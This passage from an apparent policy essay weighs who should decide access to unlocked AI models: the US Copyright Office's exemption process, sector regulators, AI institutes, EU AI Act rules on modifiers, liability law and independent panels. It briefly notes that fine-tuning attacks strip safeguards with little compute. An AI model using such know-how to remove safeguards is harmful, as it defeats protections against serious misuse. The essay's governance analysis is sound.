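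The Copyright Office has about 450 full-time employees and a basic budget of less than $100 million, according to the Register's statement to a Senate subcommittee (Perlmutter, 2026, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*). Much of its staff's work is registering copyrights, with 415,780 claims in fiscal year 2025. They have little reason to know whether a fine-tuned model could help someone grow anthrax.

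The 2024 proceeding also showed how much depends on who decides. The NTIA wanted to let people break locks to repair all kinds of commercial and industrial equipment. The Register recommended, and the Librarian granted, a new exemption only for equipment that shops and restaurants use to prepare food. The Register also advised against an exemption for AI research that the NTIA supported. The NTIA supported broader exemptions for preserving software and video games as well. Both agencies had the same evidence, but the Register was applying copyright law, while the NTIA also stressed competition and the national importance of independent AI research. Zambrano Ramos concluded that the process had nearly reached the limits of what the statute allows, and noted that new problems would have to wait until at least 2027.

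Courts have been able to review the exemptions since 2024, but Reid doubts that many people will sue, because supporters of exemptions often rely on free legal help and copyright owners want to stay on good terms with the Copyright Office. Court review is most useful to those who can afford to sue, such as the medical device manufacturers who did.

The Librarian has rarely rejected the Register's recommendations, but a second decider can matter a great deal to the people affected even if it seldom intervenes. Reid reviewed the public record and found that the Librarian had usually adopted the recommendation with a single paragraph of standard wording. Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Office, disagrees that the Library merely approves what the Register sends it. The one clear rejection in 25 years was in 2010, when the Register advised against renewing an exemption that made e-books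 accessible to people with disabilities, and the Librarian, James Billington, renewed it anyway.

### The dispute over who runs it

President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The next day, the Copyright Office published a draft report in which it concluded that training AI on copyrighted works is sometimes fair use and sometimes not. On 10 May, Trump tried to dismiss the Register, Shira Perlmutter, who led the Office. The timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason.

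Perlmutter sued. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit ordered officials not to interfere with her work during her appeal, and on 1 October it refused to reconsider (Law360, *Mealey's Copyright*, 2025). The Supreme Court left her in place on 30 June 2026 (CBS News, *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, 2026). The administration has since asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to remove her while the case continues (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

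Congress may change the Register's job. On 8 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* (Congressional Record, 2026), by voice vote. Under the bill, the president would appoint the Register for ten years, with the Senate's consent. Senior members of both parties would recommend three candidates whom the president "may consider". The Register would issue exemptions alone, so a Librarian could no longer overrule the Register, as Billington did in 2010.

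The bill would also remove a less obvious check. When the Register makes her recommendations, she now has to report the NTIA's views and comment on them. Under H.R. 6028, she would still have to consult the agency, but she would no longer have to report its views or comment on them. This could make it harder for the public to learn that the two agencies disagreed, and why.

It isn't clear which branch of government the Office would belong to. During the debate, the bill's sponsor, Morgan Griffith, described the Office as part of the executive branch. Joseph Morelle, who led for the Democrats, said the bill kept it in the legislative branch, and both urged their colleagues to vote for it. The answer could determine how easily a president can dismiss a Register who publishes something unwelcome. Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) takes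 Griffith's view in its headline and describes the bill as a step towards letting the president appoint and fire the Register. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026) says that Griffith, Morelle and the committee's chairman all affirmed in May that the Office should stay in the legislative branch. The committee then approved the bill by 11 votes to 0. Library groups had complained months earlier, in the Library Copyright Alliance's *Fast-Tracking H.R. 6028 Can Threaten Copyright Deposit & the Public Interest* (2025), that the bill left the question open.

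Griffith argues that the president should appoint the head of the Office because it does executive work. Voters would then at least know whom to blame. EFF replies that industries with a stake in copyright would lobby over each nomination, and that the Library's mission of giving people access to knowledge is a useful counterweight. It also objects that the House held no hearings on the bill. EFF doesn't consider the present Office neutral either, citing the Office's support for the Stop Online Piracy Act, a failed bill that provoked huge online protests. Perlmutter told senators that the Office belongs in the Library, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026).

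The Senate received the bill on 9 June. LegiScan's *US HB6028* showed no further action by early September, and no Senate vote has been reported since.

EFF regularly asks for exemptions, so it has an interest in who grants them, but its concern is still valid for an AI appeals body. The body's members would need protection from being fired for decisions that cost powerful companies money or annoy the government.

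### Sector regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) know much more than a copyright office about the harm a lock is meant to prevent. They could draw distinctions that settled more than any general argument about safety and freedom. The EPA could tell farmers that a temporary change during a repair isn't tampering, and the FDA could distinguish servicing a scanner from remanufacturing it.

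The FDA can also decide quickly. Under a scheme called expanded access, a doctor whose seriously ill patient has no other options can ask the FDA for permission to use an experimental drug. The agency allows about 99% of requests and typically answers emergency ones within hours. It can do this because each request comes from a licensed doctor and usually concerns one patient. But the FDA can't make a manufacturer supply the drug, and a scheme for models that copied expanded access would likewise leave developers free to refuse.

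Regulators have their own reason to be cautious, because people blame them more for disasters than for missed benefits. The EPA defended an overly broad lock in 2015 and took eight years to tell farmers in writing that the law allowed independent repair. Each agency can also assess only part of what a general model can do. The FDA could judge whether the laboratory's model identifies organisms safely, but not whether the same weights could help someone break into a power grid. The penetration tester and the AI safety researcher have no obvious regulator to ask.

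### A national AI institute or regulator

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, test models but don't sell them. They could judge whether a model's tamper resistance works and whether attackers have an equally good alternative. But they have no procedure for hearing a hospital's petition for an exemption. They also depend on developers' cooperation for much of their early access to unreleased models, which may make them hesitate to overrule those developers.

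The US government has already decided who may use certain models, for example through its export controls on Claude Mythos 5. Export controls let officials act quickly, but they exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Whether a hospital needs a model to read its own culture results is a very different question.

Some legislators want a more permanent system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying their most powerful systems without taking part. This would give the government a say in what developers release, but approving a release doesn't settle whether a particular laboratory should later get an unlocked version.

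A regulator with legal powers could order developers to produce evidence, while an institute without those powers would depend on their cooperation. Critics worry that large developers would come to dominate the regulator, because they would supply most of its information and many of its future staff. Requiring the regulator to publish the reasons for its decisions and hear from users would help, although some evidence about dangerous abilities would have to stay secret.

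### How the EU treats people who modify models

The European Union has gone further than the United States in assigning duties to people who modify general-purpose models. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on applying it to these models. The Act puts most duties on a model's provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

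The Commission uses computing as a rule of thumb. If F is the number of calculations used to train the original model and f the number used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

f > F ÷ 3.

Modifiers often can't find out how many calculations were used to train the original model. In that case, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they can use a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for any other model.

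The hospital laboratory would be far below the limit. The computing needed for full fine-tuning of the same model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, so the laboratory would have to use more than 4.3 trillion to reach the limit, or almost nine billion clinical notes at 500 tokens each.

Unfortunately, an attacker would also fall far below the threshold, because it measures effort, and removing a safeguard takes very little effort compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 0.06% as much text as the original training used, roughly 600 times too little to reach the threshold.

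The broader legal test might still cover such an attack, because restoring dangerous knowledge could significantly change a model's capabilities or systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who fine-tune models become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that used little computing to strip the safeguards from a powerful model could quote that sentence in its defence.

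The rule's advantages are that it is easy to apply and spares nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model from duties designed for large developers. Those who do exceed the limit have duties only for the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. But any further training that the original provider does, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's development. The provider would therefore remain responsible for an unlocked version it trained for approved laboratories.

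To deal with safeguards, legislators would need a different trigger. They could impose duties on anyone who deliberately removes a declared safeguard from a dangerous model and then shares the result, however little computing the removal took. The rule would apply to someone who posted an unlocked model online, but not to a hospital that kept its unlocked model to itself. It would be hard to enforce against anonymous users, though it would cover companies that host or sell unlocked models.

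CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies for enforcement and expects these to intensify after August 2026.

### Who pays for harm

The EU's new product liability directive covers some compensation for victims, which is separate from a provider's duties under the AI Act. The directive includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably won't apply to many people who share modified models.

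California nearly chose the opposite approach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Responsibility for a fine-tuned version would have passed to the person or company that fine-tuned it only if they had used a very large amount of computing power that cost more than $10 million. Supporters thought this would make developers consider, before release, how easily others could remove the safeguards. Opponents said that no developer could control what strangers did with published weights, and that the bill would discourage open release.

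Responsibility for harm should depend on who could have prevented it. It is fair to hold a developer responsible for releasing a dangerous model with a safeguard it knew was weak, or for exaggerating how well the safeguard resists tampering. It is much less fair to blame the developer when an approved laboratory ignores its security conditions and leaks the model. A developer that hosts the unlocked model should therefore bear more responsibility than one that has given the weights to an approved user.

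Liability rules also affect which users developers approve. If developers have to pay whenever an approved user causes harm, but lose nothing when they turn away an honest one, they will turn away too many honest users. A law that shielded developers from liability for approved users they had checked properly would reduce that bias. Victims would then need another source of compensation, such as insurance that users have to buy.

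### The legislature

Of the candidates, only legislators can allow people to supply tools as well as use them, create a safe harbour that binds every company, or change who is liable. They also have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, which is not a technical question.

Legislatures are slow, however, even when experts agree. In 2017, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress make some exemptions permanent, including ones for repair and security research. Perlmutter was still asking for this in May 2026. Detailed laws about AI also go out of date quickly. The EU had to revise its AI Act within two years, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The revision became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

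American states have moved faster than Congress on right-to-repair laws, and might do so on AI. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A state that wrote its own rules for access to unlocked models might have to defend them in court.

Ordinary people also have little access to legislatures in practice. A hospital can write to its representative, but it will compete for attention with companies that employ lobbyists. A statute should therefore settle general questions, such as what kinds of harm justify a lock, and leave individual applications for exemptions to someone else.

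### An independent panel

A panel could include both people who understand models and specialists in biology or computer security. It does not have to be part of a government or a company.

A dispute over bird-flu research shows what such panels can and can't do. By 2011 two research groups had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread between ferrets. That December a US advisory board of scientists and other experts recommended that journals publish their papers without the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted the government to give those details to people with a good reason to have them, essentially a plan for verified access. Officials failed to set up a workable system. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

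The board had the right expertise and answered within months, but it could only advise. Its recommendation also depended on an access system that didn't exist. The episode shows the risk of restricting dangerous information before working out how legitimate users will get it.

Companies can choose to give a panel real power. Meta, for example, funds an Oversight Board through a trust and has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board hears a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, and Meta doesn't have to follow its advice on general policy. A similar board could work better for unlocked models, because far fewer people would apply for one than complain about a deleted post. Critics of such panels ask who chooses and pays the members, and whether people nobody elected should take risks on the public's behalf. The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act partly addresses these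 concerns, since its members must be independent of AI developers. That panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but it doesn't hear appeals from users.

### Dividing the decisions

None of the candidates meets all five criteria, but they could share the work. This is one way to do it:

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviours to lock | The legislature names the kinds of harm, the developer designs the lock, and an AI regulator checks whether it is too broad | A court |
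| Who counts as a legitimate user | The developer, by a fixed deadline and with written reasons | An independent panel |
| What happens on appeal | The panel, with advice from the relevant sector regulator | A court, if the panel breaks its rules or ignores evidence |
| Who answers for harm | The legislature sets the rule and courts apply it | Higher courts |

The developer would keep the tasks that require detailed knowledge of its model, but would lose the final say over applicants who might compete with it or criticise it. The laboratory would get a quick first answer and, if refused, could appeal to a panel that understands microbiology. The regulator would see the panel's decisions, and could conclude from a run of successful appeals by clinical laboratories that the lock was too broad.

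The main objection is that four bodies can be worse than one. Each may assume that another has checked the danger, as happened when the Copyright Office left safety to other agencies. The laboratory might also spend a year going from one body to the next. Deadlines would help, but an agency that must answer quickly can refuse whatever it hasn't had time to study. Small developers may be unable to afford the procedure, so it should apply only to models whose safeguards protect against serious harm. The procedure also wouldn't cover models released by developers in countries that don't take part.

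Forcing a developer to hand over dangerous weights against its judgement would be drastic, and irreversible if the weights leaked. A panel could usually order hosted access or hosted fine-tuning instead. It would order the developer to hand over the weights only if the applicant showed that nothing else would work.

How decisions are combined matters as much as who makes them. Suppose the developer and the panel each wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants and wrongly approve 10% of dishonest ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both have to approve, as with experimental drugs, the system approves only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dishonest applicants, but it refuses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of honest ones. If the panel instead hears only appeals against the developer's refusals, and everyone who is refused appeals, the system refuses only 1% of honest applicants but approves 19% of dishonest ones.

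The numbers are invented, and in practice the two bodies would sometimes make the same mistake, because a convincing forgery may fool both. But the comparison suggests that the procedure should depend on the danger. For work on pandemic viruses, where one wrong approval could be catastrophic, both bodies should have to agree. For the infectious-disease laboratory, an appeal is enough, as long as its model can't help anyone make a weapon.

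A less centralised arrangement would borrow from New Zealand's system of qualified persons. An AI regulator would accredit some university hospitals and research institutes, which could then approve users in their own fields and run unlocked models for them. A small clinic could apply to a hospital that already knows its doctors, and an independent security researcher could work under a university's supervision. The institution would be liable if it were careless. This would be faster and more open than applying to a distant company. But every institution that held the weights would add to the risk of a leak, and some would be too lenient with their colleagues. The regulator would have to accredit only a few institutions, inspect them and withdraw accreditation if they failed. Alternatively, the institutions could approve users while the developer hosts the model.

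Most of these arrangements need new laws, but a developer could set up an outside appeals panel by contract, promise to follow its decisions on access, and publish the results. The panel would lack a regulator's powers, and the developer could abolish it when the contract ended. Still, a laboratory that was refused access could appeal to someone other than the developer.
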